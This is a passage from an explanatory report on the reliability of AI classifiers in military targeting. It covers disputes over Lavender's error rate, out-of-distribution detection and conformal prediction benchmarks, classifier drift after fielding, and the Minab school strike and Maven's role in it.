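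The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. In April 2024, it told the Guardian that it does not use any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. A fuller statement from the IDF (2024), updated in October 2026, describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing existing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives. Under IDF rules, an analyst must independently examine each proposed target, an authorised officer must approve it, and a commander must assess each strike individually. The statement does not include an error rate.

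The denial of prediction is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation, in which the officer described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" and, according to +972 Magazine, spoke of ranking the results and setting a threshold. It is harder to establish whether analysts really examined each name. If they did, the 90 per cent figure applies to leads, and a thorough independent review could have removed many of the errors. If they didn't, it applies to the people the military tried to kill. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the reports without access to the systems. A later Washington Post investigation, as summarised by The Jerusalem Post, found that senior Israeli officers had debated whether the recommendations received enough scrutiny.

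The officers also said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Diario TI's *Qué se sabe de la tecnología que Israel usa para elegir objetivos* reports that a New York Times investigation, which drew on more than 100 soldiers and officials, found a similar limit for planned strikes. The limit rose from zero to 20 on 7 October 2023 and fell to 10 on 5 November, and by late January 2024 almost all such strikes needed special approval. The IDF could still assess each strike individually, as it says it does, but a general limit sets the acceptable number of civilian deaths before anyone has looked at the particular house.

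The 2026 documentary *NAZA* was co-directed by Yuval Abraham, who also wrote the +972 investigation. In it, an anonymous interviewee gives a different error rate, saying that Lavender linked 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers to Hamas members with a 15 per cent margin of error. A lower threshold would produce a longer list with more errors, but the interviewee's figure is for phone numbers rather than people, and it comes without a date or a threshold. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* criticises the film for giving too little detail for anyone to check its allegations. Abraham replied that the filmmakers, working with the Guardian, had verified the witnesses' identities and the cases they discussed.

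Casualty figures can't establish a classifier's precision either. Abraham reported in 2025 that an internal Israeli database listed some 8,900 militants killed, which implied that at least 83 per cent of the dead in Gaza were civilians. That share covers deaths from every kind of attack, and it depends on who was near each target as well as on who the target was. If a classifier marked only militants, and each strike killed the target and ten of his civilian relatives, 91 per cent of the dead would be civilians.

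## Can a classifier tell that an input is unfamiliar?

A confidence score can be as high for a tractor as for a tank, so researchers have devised other scores to measure how unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), an input is. An OOD input can be an object the classifier was trained to recognize but in new conditions, such as a tank under snow, or an object outside its classes, such as the tractor. With a reliable OOD score, a system could withhold a doubtful label and pass the image to an analyst. Public tests of these scores use open collections of photographs and radar images, not data from fielded systems.

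### How the scores work

The simplest OOD score is 1 minus the confidence score, so a confidence score of 0.90 gives an OOD score of 0.10. It shares softmax's weakness of depending only on the gaps between the raw outputs.

The energy score also takes account of the size of the classifier's raw outputs. It is the negative natural logarithm of the sum that softmax divides by. Large raw outputs give a low energy, which is taken as a sign that the input is familiar.

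| Raw outputs for tank, truck and bus | Confidence score | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0, 1.5, 0.5 | 0.90 | −4.1 |
| −1.0, −3.5, −4.5 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| 12.0, 4.5, 1.5 | 0.999 | −12.0 |

Subtracting 5 from every output leaves the confidence score at 0.90 but raises the energy, so the energy score reflects the weaker evidence and the softmax score does not. Tripling the outputs lowers the energy. Inputs far from the training data can produce very large outputs, in which case their energy scores indicate that they are more familiar than an ordinary tank.

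Other methods use the network's features, the several hundred or several thousand numbers it computes from each image before the raw outputs. Developers can average the features of all training images in each class, then measure how far a new image's features are from the nearest average. A common version, the Mahalanobis distance, also accounts for how widely each feature normally varies. A nearest-neighbour score instead measures the distance to the most similar individual training images.

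In the earlier example, a classifier that used only length gave a 25-metre railway carriage a score of over 0.9999 as a bus. If the training buses averaged 11 metres, the carriage is 14 metres from the average, while no real bus was more than about a metre from it, so the error can be detected from the distance. But an 11-metre log would have a distance of zero, because the classifier measures only length.

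Disagreement among the separately trained networks of an ensemble is another possible warning. Dropout provides a similar measure but requires training only one network. It switches off a random share of the network's units, and developers normally use it only during training. If they leave it on afterwards and run the same image ten times, they get ten slightly different sets of scores, and the variation among them serves as the OOD score.

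### AUROC, the usual measure of success

Researchers mostly compare OOD scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs flagged against the share of familiar ones wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. *SG-OIF* (2025) notes that the area equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example, here an unfamiliar input, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

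Suppose two tractors have OOD scores of 0.40 and 0.15, and three tanks have 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. The tractor has the higher score in five of the six possible tractor-tank pairs, so the AUROC is 5 ÷ 6, or 83 per cent. Random scores would give 50 per cent. A figure below 50 means that the method tends to give familiar inputs higher OOD scores than unfamiliar ones.

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a working system has to use one. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 81.6 for the softmax score on civilian photographs. But with the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of familiar photographs, it also accepted 57 per cent of unfamiliar ones. When unfamiliar objects are rare, most flags are also wrong. If 100 of 10,000 objects are unfamiliar, a system with these error rates flags 43 of them along with 495 familiar objects,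 so only 8 per cent of its flags are right.

The same tests show how much the ranking of methods depends on what the unfamiliar images contain:

| OOD score | AUROC, classes closely related to the training classes | AUROC, photographs of textures | Average AUROC over five collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 72.1 | 82.4 | 81.6 |
| Energy | 72.1 | 88.7 | 84.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48.5 | 89.8 | 66.7 |

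Mahalanobis distance was the best of the three methods on textures but no better than chance on related classes. *TriScore* (2026) withheld some classes from training on four collections of small images and found that the choice of method made little difference. Average AUROC was 83.4 for softmax, 84.6 for energy and 84.9 for nearest neighbours, while the softmax figure ranged from 72 to 96 across the collections.

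*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025), partly funded by the US Navy, compared 22 scores. Softmax-based scores were best at finding mistakes on familiar images. For convolutional networks, an older design, energy and similar scores did best on mildly unfamiliar images, and feature-based scores became more competitive as the images became less familiar. Transformers, a newer design, followed a different pattern.

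An armed force rarely knows in advance which kind of unfamiliar object it will meet, so it can't pick the score best suited to that kind. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict a shortlist of good scores from measurements of the trained network alone. This worked when they moved from one convolutional network to another. On 47 networks trained on the larger ImageNet collection, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well as the predicted one.

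### Unlisted ships in radar images

Ships are a harder test. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues, 2026) uses two public collections of radar images of civilian ships. FUSARShip comes from China's Gaofen-3 satellite and resolves details of about 1.5 metres. OpenSARShip comes from Europe's Sentinel-1 and resolves about 20 metres, so a 200-metre ship spans only about ten resolution cells. The team kept six pretrained satellite-imagery models unchanged and trained a small classifier on top of each to recognise cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels.

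They reported both ordinary accuracy and balanced accuracy, which is the average of the recall for each class. With three classes, a model that gives every ship the same label has a balanced accuracy of 33.3 per cent.

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy, range over six models (%) | Balanced accuracy, range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUSARShip | FUSARShip | 66.3–75.7 | 47.2–73.4 |
| OpenSARShip | OpenSARShip | 73.1–76.1 | 36.0–53.2 |
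| FUSARShip | OpenSARShip | 29.4–58.2 | 29.3–45.6 |
| OpenSARShip | FUSARShip | 53.6–64.5 | 30.5–33.3 |

Of the six models, Prithvi had the highest accuracy when moved from OpenSARShip to FUSARShip, at 64.5 per cent, but its balanced accuracy was 33.3 per cent. It correctly labelled 99.8 per cent of the cargo ships, 0.3 per cent of the fishing vessels and none of the tankers. Cargo ships make up 64.5 per cent of FUSARShip, so labelling every ship as cargo would have been equally accurate. Prithvi already had this problem on OpenSARShip, where 73 per cent of the ships are cargo ships. It was 73.1 per cent accurate there and labelled practically every cargo ship correctly, but it missed every tanker.

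The team then removed one class at a time from training and checked whether four OOD scores could separate the unlisted ships from the listed ones. These are the AUROCs for the best of the six models in each case:

| Unlisted class | Collection | Softmax | Dropout | Distance to nearest class average | Distance to overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo | FUSARShip | 62.9 | 51.7 | 59.6 | 55.4 |
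| Fishing | FUSARShip | 42.1 | 49.0 | 66.3 | 58.1 |
| Tanker | FUSARShip | 42.5 | 50.2 | 87.9 | 86.2 |
| Cargo | OpenSARShip | 45.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 55.6 |
| Fishing | OpenSARShip | 75.0 | 52.0 | 82.9 | 83.7 |
| Tanker | OpenSARShip | 58.4 | 51.5 | 48.0 | 48.7 |

For three of the six combinations, even the best softmax figure is below 50, so all six models tended to be more confident about the unlisted ships than about the listed ones. Reversing the score would turn 42 into 58 for the fishing vessels in FUSARShip, but it would also turn 75 into 25 for those in OpenSARShip, and an operator could not know which case applied.

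Distance to the class averages did better overall, though it ranged from excellent for tankers in one collection to useless for tankers in the other. Dropout performed near chance throughout. This is weak evidence against dropout in general, because the team ran each image only ten times and applied dropout only to the small classifier on top, so the features computed by the large model underneath were the same in every run.

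Taking the best of six models overstates the performance of every method in the table. A navy could pick the best model this way only if it had images of the unlisted ships, and it could then use those images to add the class to the list.

Accuracy on the listed classes didn't predict how well a model detected the unlisted one either. With cargo ships removed from FUSARShip, the best model classified the other two types with 97 per cent accuracy, yet no score reached an AUROC of 63 for detecting the missing cargo ships. Awais and colleagues suggest that an unlisted class may share a region of the feature space with the listed ones, even when the network separates the listed classes well. They recommend feature distance as the main warning for unlisted classes, but it was poor at finding ordinary mistakes among listed ships. In the matched tests, distance to the nearest class average distinguished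 wrong labels from right ones with an AUROC between 42 and 57.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025), a US Navy and Air Force laboratory study, examines this gap directly using public data on military vehicles. The dataset, called SAMPLE, pairs real MSTAR radar images of ten vehicle types with simulated copies. The researchers trained 50 classifiers, identical except for their random starting weights, on 806 simulated images with heavy random noise added.

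The noise made the training images look less like real ones but forced the classifiers to ignore fine detail. On a set of real images, classifiers trained without noise scored between 11 and 26 per cent, while those trained with the chosen amount scored between 73 and 92 per cent.

The team measured unfamiliarity with a nearest-neighbour score, using 10,000 noisy simulated images as the reference set:

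1. Run every reference image through the classifier and scale its list of features to a length of 1.
2. Measure the distance from each reference image to its nearest neighbour in the set.
3. Set the cut-off at the distance that 99 per cent of the reference images fall within.
4. Flag a new image as an outlier if its nearest reference image lies beyond the cut-off.

About 1 per cent of familiar images should therefore get a flag by mistake. The team chose four classifiers, A to D, that covered the range of accuracy on real images, and tested each on four sets of radar images:

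| Test images | Classifier | Flagged (%) | All images: correct (%) | Unflagged: correct (%) | Flagged: correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, noisy (10,000) | A | 1.6 | 95.7 | 95.9 | 82.7 |
| | B | 1.3 | 93.7 | 94.0 | 69.2 |
| | C | 1.6 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 80.0 |
| | D | 1.6 | 96.1 | 96.4 | 74.4 |
| Simulated, clean (1,345) | A | 66.2 | 98.4 | 98.9 | 98.2 |
| | B | 92.0 | 91.0 | 83.2 | 91.7 |
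| | C | 48.3 | 99.1 | 99.9 | 98.3 |
| | D | 90.6 | 93.5 | 96.1 | 93.2 |
| Real, 13.5–17.5° (1,345) | A | 30.2 | 69.0 | 76.3 | 52.2 |
| | B | 30.3 | 79.9 | 84.7 | 68.6 |
| | C | 15.8 | 81.1 | 82.8 | 72.3 |
| | D | 32.1 | 87.2 | 91.7 | 77.8 |
| Real, about 30° (114) | A | 87.7 | 26.3 | 35.7 | 25.0 |
| | B | 88.6 | 67.5 | 61.5 | 68.3 |
| | C | 81.6 | 44.7 | 71.4 | 38.7 |
| | D | 95.6 | 80.7 | 100.0 | 79.8 |

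The method flagged 48 to 92 per cent of the clean simulated images, but the classifiers got 91 to 99 per cent of those images right. It flagged only 16 to 32 per cent of the real images taken at similar angles, and the classifiers did worse on them. Anyone who used the flag rate to predict accuracy would have wrongly expected the classifiers to do better on the real images.

Accuracy on clean images is high partly because about 60 per cent of them are the originals from which the team made the noisy training images, so the classifiers had already learned those views of the vehicles. The team also used some of the real images to choose the amount of noise, which may slightly inflate the results on real images. Neither point makes the flag rate a good guide to accuracy.

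Among the real images at the usual angles, however, all four classifiers were right less often on flagged images than on unflagged ones, by 10 to 24 percentage points. At the extremes, the flag caught all 7,200 photographs of small objects and all 7,200 images of pure noise.

There is less evidence at 30 degrees, with only 114 images of two vehicle types. Between 5 and 21 of them were not flagged, so the percentages for unflagged images mean little. Classifier D had the highest flag rate on this set and was also the most accurate. Across all 50 classifiers, average accuracy per class on these images ranged from 10.5 to 95.6 per cent, although the classifiers differed only in their random starting weights. The share of images not flagged had almost no correlation with this accuracy. An armed force that tests a classifier from one training run and fields one from another could get a very different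 classifier.

### Why unlisted objects are hard to recognise

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that choosing a different score does not solve the underlying problem. Softmax measures how strongly the network's outputs favour one listed class over the others, energy measures how large those outputs are, and feature distance measures how unusual the network's internal numbers are. None of these is the probability that the image comes from outside the training distribution. Training a network only to tell trucks from cars also does not require it to learn what distinguishes a dog from both.

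They demonstrated this by training a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showing it dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 53.7. Uncertainty can also be high for familiar images. Some ImageNet photographs contain objects from several of the listed classes, so more than one label is correct. Scores based on the network's outputs separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 60.

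Using larger models improves the detection of unfamiliar inputs only slowly. To estimate the best result any feature-based method could achieve, the team trained a separate model on features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real user would not have the unfamiliar ones. Even with features from the largest DINOv2 model they tried, this separate model had an error of more than 5 per cent on unlisted classes similar to the listed ones, and the practical methods did worse.

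The obvious remedies have drawbacks. Developers can train the network to give low confidence to a collection of unrelated images. In one test on small photographs, this improved the detection of most unlisted classes but cut accuracy on listed objects in new conditions by more than 10 percentage points. A military classifier trained this way would be somewhat better at flagging an unlisted object, such as a tractor, but somewhat worse at recognising a tank in snow. In an ensemble, the networks' predictions become more alike as the training set grows, even for objects that none of them was trained on.

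To test an "other" class, Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines. An "other" class may still be useful to an army, which can photograph the tractors, buses and lorries of a district and train on them as examples of "other", though it cannot do this for a vehicle that the enemy has not yet shown.

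The critique applies most strongly to unlisted objects that resemble listed ones. AUROCs in the 80s and 90s on other images are real achievements, and a score that detects a broken camera or a badly corrupted image is useful. But the absence of a warning from that score is not evidence that a vehicle belongs to a listed class.

### When should the system give no label?

Withholding a label is called abstention. Its value depends on how many labels the system gives up and how many errors remain among the rest. The share of inputs that still get a label is the coverage, and the share of those labels that are wrong is the risk. In the earlier test of 1,000 labels, an abstaining system would produce these results:

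| Lowest confidence score shown | Coverage (%) | Wrong labels among those shown (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100 | 24.0 |
| 0.80 | 80 | 17.5 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 10.0 |

Plotting risk against coverage at every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is a common measure of how well a score supports abstention, with a smaller area being better. Unlike the AUROC for unfamiliar inputs, this area measures how well a score detects wrong labels, whatever caused them.

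In the laboratory study, the flag covered 32 per cent of classifier D's real images at the usual angles and 56 per cent of its errors on them. If a unit had handed the flagged images to analysts, the classifier's accuracy on the rest would have risen from 87.2 to 91.7 per cent. For classifier C, the flag covered 16 per cent of the images and 23 per cent of the errors, so it did better than choosing images at random but missed most of the errors. On the clean simulated images, the flag covered 92 per cent of classifier B's images, and its accuracy on the rest would have been lower.

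Abstention also shifts work to analysts. A system that withholds a third of its labels in good weather may withhold nearly all of them after the first snow, when the analysts are busiest.

### Conformal prediction returns a set of labels

Conformal prediction, which the search-and-rescue team tried, gives a set of possible labels instead of a single label or none, with a guarantee about how often the set includes the right class. Aaron Roth of the University of Pennsylvania illustrated its use at a 2022 workshop on AI for the US Army, according to the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023). In his example, a grainy picture of a small rodent may not be clear enough to tell whether the animal is a squirrel, a weasel or a muskrat, but it is clear enough to rule out a truck.

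Suppose developers want the set to include the right class 80 per cent of the time, and have kept nine labelled images out of training. For each image, they subtract the score of its true class from 1. From lowest to highest, the results are 0.03, 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.35, 0.60, 0.85 and 0.93. Under the rule in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026), the cut-off's position in this list is the target multiplied by one more than the number of images, rounded up. Here 0.80 × 10 is 8, so the cut-off is the eighth value, 0.85. The set for a new image includes every class with a score of at least 1 − 0.85, or 0.15.

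| Tank | Truck | Bus | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | Tank |
| 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | Tank, truck |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | Tank, truck, bus |

If the new image comes from the same source as the nine, the value for its true class is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten values are put in order. In eight of those places it is no higher than the cut-off, which gives the guarantee. The guarantee does not require a good classifier or calibrated scores, but a poor classifier produces larger sets.

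The guarantee is an average over all images, so it can hold even when coverage of one group is very poor. Roth pointed out that a group making up less than 5 per cent of a population could have no coverage at all while overall coverage stayed at 95 per cent. If 4 per cent of the vehicles are tanks, for example, every set for a tank could leave out "tank". Developers can calculate a separate cut-off for each class if they have enough examples of each.

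### Distribution shift breaks the guarantee

The argument about ten equally likely places fails when the new image comes from a different source. Suppose snow lowers the scores, so that four vehicles in ten get less than 0.15 for their true class. The sets then include the right class only 60 per cent of the time, instead of the stated 80 per cent. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) notes that a move to easier conditions has the opposite effect, making the sets larger than necessary.

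Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, measured how distribution shift affected coverage on civilian data, with a target of 90 per cent. When they applied a model that recognises human actions to data recorded with different sensors, coverage fell to 50 per cent, and to zero for the worst action. The sets contained 0.72 labels on average, so more than a quarter of them must have been empty. In another test, a model calibrated on clip art and applied to photographs averaged 98 per cent coverage, but only 19 per cent for its worst class. Using a separate cut-off for each class raised coverage of the worst class to 86 per cent and roughly doubled the size of the sets, but made almost no difference in the action test.

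A system can always maintain its coverage by returning every class, as the standard method did in the search-and-rescue study, but the operator learns nothing from a list of classes they already knew. Even the full set is wrong for the tractor, which belongs to none of those classes.

Smaller sets vary in usefulness too. "Tank or armoured personnel carrier" may give a commander enough information, but with "tank or bus" the commander still doesn't know whether the vehicle is military.

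### Adaptive sets need to know when they were wrong

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the sets grow after mistakes and shrink after successes. Their method keeps a running value for the permitted error rate and updates it after each prediction:

new permitted rate = old permitted rate + step × (target error rate − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the set left out the true class and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.10 and their step of 0.005, a miss lowers the permitted error rate by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes therefore offset one miss, which pulls the long-run error rate towards one in ten. If the permitted rate drops below zero, the set includes every class. Starting from 0.10, this takes 23 misses in a row.

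The long-run guarantee holds under any shift, but it can be too loose to be useful until after many predictions. With these settings, the gap between the actual and target error rates is at most 181 divided by the number of predictions, so the average error rate is guaranteed to be within ten percentage points of the target only after 1,810 predictions. That limit is for the worst case, and on share prices the method stayed close to its target even through the 2008 financial crisis. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) reports that newer versions kept coverage near 90 per cent on photographs while the type or strength of distortion changed.

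Methods of this kind typically assume that the true label arrives after every prediction, as *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) points out, but a unit in combat can rarely count on that. Some variants need less feedback, for instance learning the true label only when the prediction set contained it. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) deals with labels that arrive late, and stresses that they must still be relevant to the current case. If a patrol confirms on Thursday what a drone saw in the snow on Monday, the snow may have melted by the time the system receives the label. Patrols also tend to visit the objects that the system marked as tanks, so a tank that it labelled a truck may never produce any feedback.

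In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) reduce the damage from gradual change by giving recent labelled examples more weight. This method also needs recent labels, and Han and colleagues proved that collecting more unlabelled images can't replace those labels in general. For example, a thousand blurred shapes in snow could be mostly tanks or mostly trucks, and the images would look the same either way. A method without labels must return the same sets of possible classes in both cases, so to be safe in one it must include unnecessary classes in the other. The proof allows for exceptions when developers know how the conditions changed, for example if only the shares of the classes differ.

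Otherwise somebody has to verify a sample from the new conditions. Zhou and colleagues use part of such a sample to train a second model that predicts where the original classifier will be wrong, and use the rest to calibrate the sets. This improved coverage on difficult inputs in their tests on simulated and real civilian data. Han and colleagues calculate how many labels are needed for a stricter guarantee that covers each class separately. With ten vehicle types, their formula requires at least 57 verified examples of each to guarantee 90 per cent coverage per type with 95 per cent confidence in the whole result. If a type has fewer examples, the method has to include it in every set. If one object in 1,000 is a tank, a unit that checks objects at random would have to verify about 57,000 to find 57 tanks.

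## How does a fielded classifier go out of date, and can the loss be measured without ground truth?

A classifier's weights stay the same after fielding unless someone retrains it, while the vehicles, the landscape and the sensors change. Drift means both this distribution shift over time and the loss of accuracy it causes.

### What changes after fielding

Some drift is seasonal, and some occurs because the terrain changes whenever the front moves. Trees that hid half a vehicle in July are bare in December, and snow then changes the ground around the vehicle. Accuracy may recover in spring, so a good test result in one month is weak evidence about accuracy in another.

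Equipment also changes as new types enter service and old ones are fitted with new antennas or armour. In Ukraine, crews on both sides have welded metal cages over their tanks as protection against drones, which changes how the tanks look in drone and satellite images. Unlike the weather, camouflage and decoys are chosen by the enemy. If one kind seems to work, more units will adopt it, and the classifier's errors will become more frequent where they help the enemy most.

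An armed force also causes drift when it replaces a camera with one of a different resolution or updates the software that sharpens and compresses images. An analyst may notice no difference, but the pixel values that reach the model have changed. Drift from a software update is the easiest kind to measure, because developers can run their old labelled images through the new software and count the errors before anyone uses it. After a change of sensor, they need new images of known objects.

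*Exploring the potential of AlphaEarth and TESSERA embeddings* (2026) measured drift in civilian satellite data from five Swiss cities, a mild test because it covered only one year in a peaceful country. Models trained on 2024 images classified land by its buildings and vegetation, first in that year's images and then in images from 2025. Accuracy generally fell in the second year, although the maps still showed each city's broad layout. TESSERA features, which are computed by a large pretrained model, gave the best results for 2024. Simpler seasonal composites of radar and optical images held up more consistently in 2025, apparently because they leave out subtle variations over time that the pretrained features capture.

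Ukraine is a much harder case, but the evidence there is press reporting. *NYT* (York, 2024), a Kyiv Independent summary of American coverage, describes Maven's results in the war as mixed. It cites Bloomberg's figures that Maven's success rate at recognising tanks drops from about 60 per cent to 30 per cent in snow. If both figures describe the same task, an unchanged model could lose half its accuracy between October and January.

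Developers can sometimes update models quickly, as when they retrained them overnight on images of the Russian column near Kyiv. That was a favourable case, because many tanks were in one place and there was little doubt about what they were. The computing may take one night, but finding and labelling images of whatever has changed can take much longer. Nobody has published how long a typical update took.

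Some Ukrainian drones also carry stored satellite and terrain data to help them reach their targets despite jamming, according to a source York cites. Such a drone could miss because that data is out of date, even if its recognition software works perfectly.

### Minab: an old record, not a failing classifier

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation republished by the Los Angeles Times. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main US intelligence database still classed it as a Guard facility.

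The change was visible in satellite images. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis which found that a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the separate entrances to 2015 or early 2016 and reports that a play area appears in images from 2017. An American analyst noted the changes in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the targeting database.

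NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting staff used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with commercial images that already showed the wall and the play area by 2019. The staff's image may have been older than reported, or too unclear to show what the building was for.

These accounts describe an old entry, made by people, that went into Maven with other potential targets and came out as a recommended target for the first day. They do not describe a model mislabelling a recent image of the school. Even if a classifier had labelled the school "building" with a perfectly calibrated score of 0.99, the entry would still have been wrong, and retraining the classifier would not have corrected it.

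Records of sites also go out of date as the sites change use. If 1 per cent of listed sites changed use each year and nobody updated the list, about 7 per cent of the entries would be wrong after seven years.

Accounts differ on how far AI contributed to the strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who blame those who compiled and checked the target lists. The article says the military uses AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas the compound was a fixed site that had probably been on a list for years. Reviewers who noticed something odd could have asked for software to compare old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators were examining whether AI models or other data tools were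 at fault.

By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry had told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command relied too much on Maven. These staff had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had failed. A person familiar with the matter said the company has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind each target.

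The databases may already have contained a warning. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a July CNN report by Cohen, cites sources who said that senior commanders, for the sake of "expediency", bypassed warnings that the intelligence was severely out of date. If the sources are right, an automatic flag for old records would have helped only if commanders had acted on it.

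The explanations are compatible, and haste made each problem worse. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and staff cuts had reduced Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one. UN investigators concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". In November, O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that former officials thought AI systems in the war had largely worked as programmed, while the people using them may have been unable to keep up. The Pentagon's own findings could resolve some of these questions, but in October officials planned to withhold them until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

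Monitoring a classifier's accuracy is meant to catch cases where the model itself mislabels what is in front of the sensor. The error at Minab was a different kind of fault, and this monitoring would not have revealed it.

### Testing whether the images have changed

A unit in the field has plenty of new images but few verified labels. One option is to test whether the new images differ from the training images, which needs no labels at all. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, takes one measurement of each image, such as its average brightness. For every possible value, it compares the share of old images at or below that value with the share of new ones. The test statistic is the largest gap:

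D = largest value of |share of old images at or below x − share of new images at or below x|

If both sets came from the same source, D would exceed the following cut-off only about 5 per cent of the time, where n and m are the numbers of old and new images:

cut-off = 1.36 × √((n + m) ÷ (n × m))

Suppose 45 per cent of the training images are darker than a certain level, but after a snowfall only 30 per cent of new images are. D is then at least 0.15. With 1,000 images in each set the cut-off is 0.061, so the test raises an alarm. With 100 in each set the cut-off is 0.19, and the test could miss the same change.

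Large samples can make the test too sensitive. With 100,000 images in each set, a gap of one percentage point is enough to trigger an alarm, even if it has no effect on accuracy. Running the test on 100 separate measurements would also produce about five false alarms when nothing had changed, unless the developers used a stricter cut-off. Video increases the number of false alarms because the formula treats 1,000 nearly identical frames as 1,000 independent images.

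Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) note in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that detecting a change in the inputs is possible but difficult in theory, and that researchers have done it in practice. However, detecting a change does not show how much accuracy the classifier has lost, if any. In the US laboratory study of simulated and real radar images, the classifiers were nearly always right on a set of images that looked very unfamiliar. A classifier can also become less accurate when the inputs look the same. For example, captured tanks that change sides may look exactly as before, although the label "hostile vehicle" is now wrong.

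### Estimating the error rate from confidence scores

Other methods try to estimate the error rate itself. The simplest, average confidence, takes the scores at face value:

estimated error rate = average of (1 − confidence score)

If the scores in the field average 0.90, the estimated error rate is 10 per cent. This estimate is right when the scores are calibrated on average for the new conditions, but drift often prevents that.

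Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence, which uses the scores only to count. It has two steps:

1. On labelled images held back from training, find the threshold t for which the share of scores below t equals the classifier's error rate.
2. In the field, use the share of scores below t as the estimated error rate.

Here is an invented example with ten labels in each set:

| | Confidence scores | Average |
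|---|---|---|
| Held-out test, two labels wrong | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55 | 0.861 |
| Field, errors unknown | 0.99, 0.97, 0.96, 0.93, 0.88, 0.82, 0.74, 0.71, 0.65, 0.50 | 0.815 |

Average confidence gives an estimated error rate of 18.5 per cent in the field. This is probably too low, because the same calculation on the test data gives 13.9 per cent, when the true rate was 20 per cent. A correction called difference of confidences adds the change in average confidence to the known test error, giving 20 + 4.6 = 24.6 per cent. Thresholded confidence uses a threshold that matches the test error, so two of the ten test scores must lie below it. A threshold of 0.75 meets this condition. Four of the field scores lie below 0.75, so the estimated field error is 40 per cent.

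The two test errors do not have to be the labels with the two lowest scores, because the method matches only the number of errors. It also uses only the order of the scores, so the estimate is unaffected if the classifier is overconfident to the same degree in the test and in the field. But if drift produces errors with scores of 0.99, they are all above the threshold and the method counts them as correct.

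Garg and colleagues found that thresholded confidence was two to four times more accurate than earlier methods on several civilian image and text datasets. A study of radar at sea had a much worse result.

### Seventy-one recordings of the sea

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a public dataset from China's Naval Aviation University. A radar at Yantai recorded two steel buoys and passing cargo ships over three days in November 2022, in sea states 2 to 5 (small waves to rough water). Zang's team added the echoes of a simulated target. The dataset is military in origin, but its objects are civilian and none of the results come from a fielded system.

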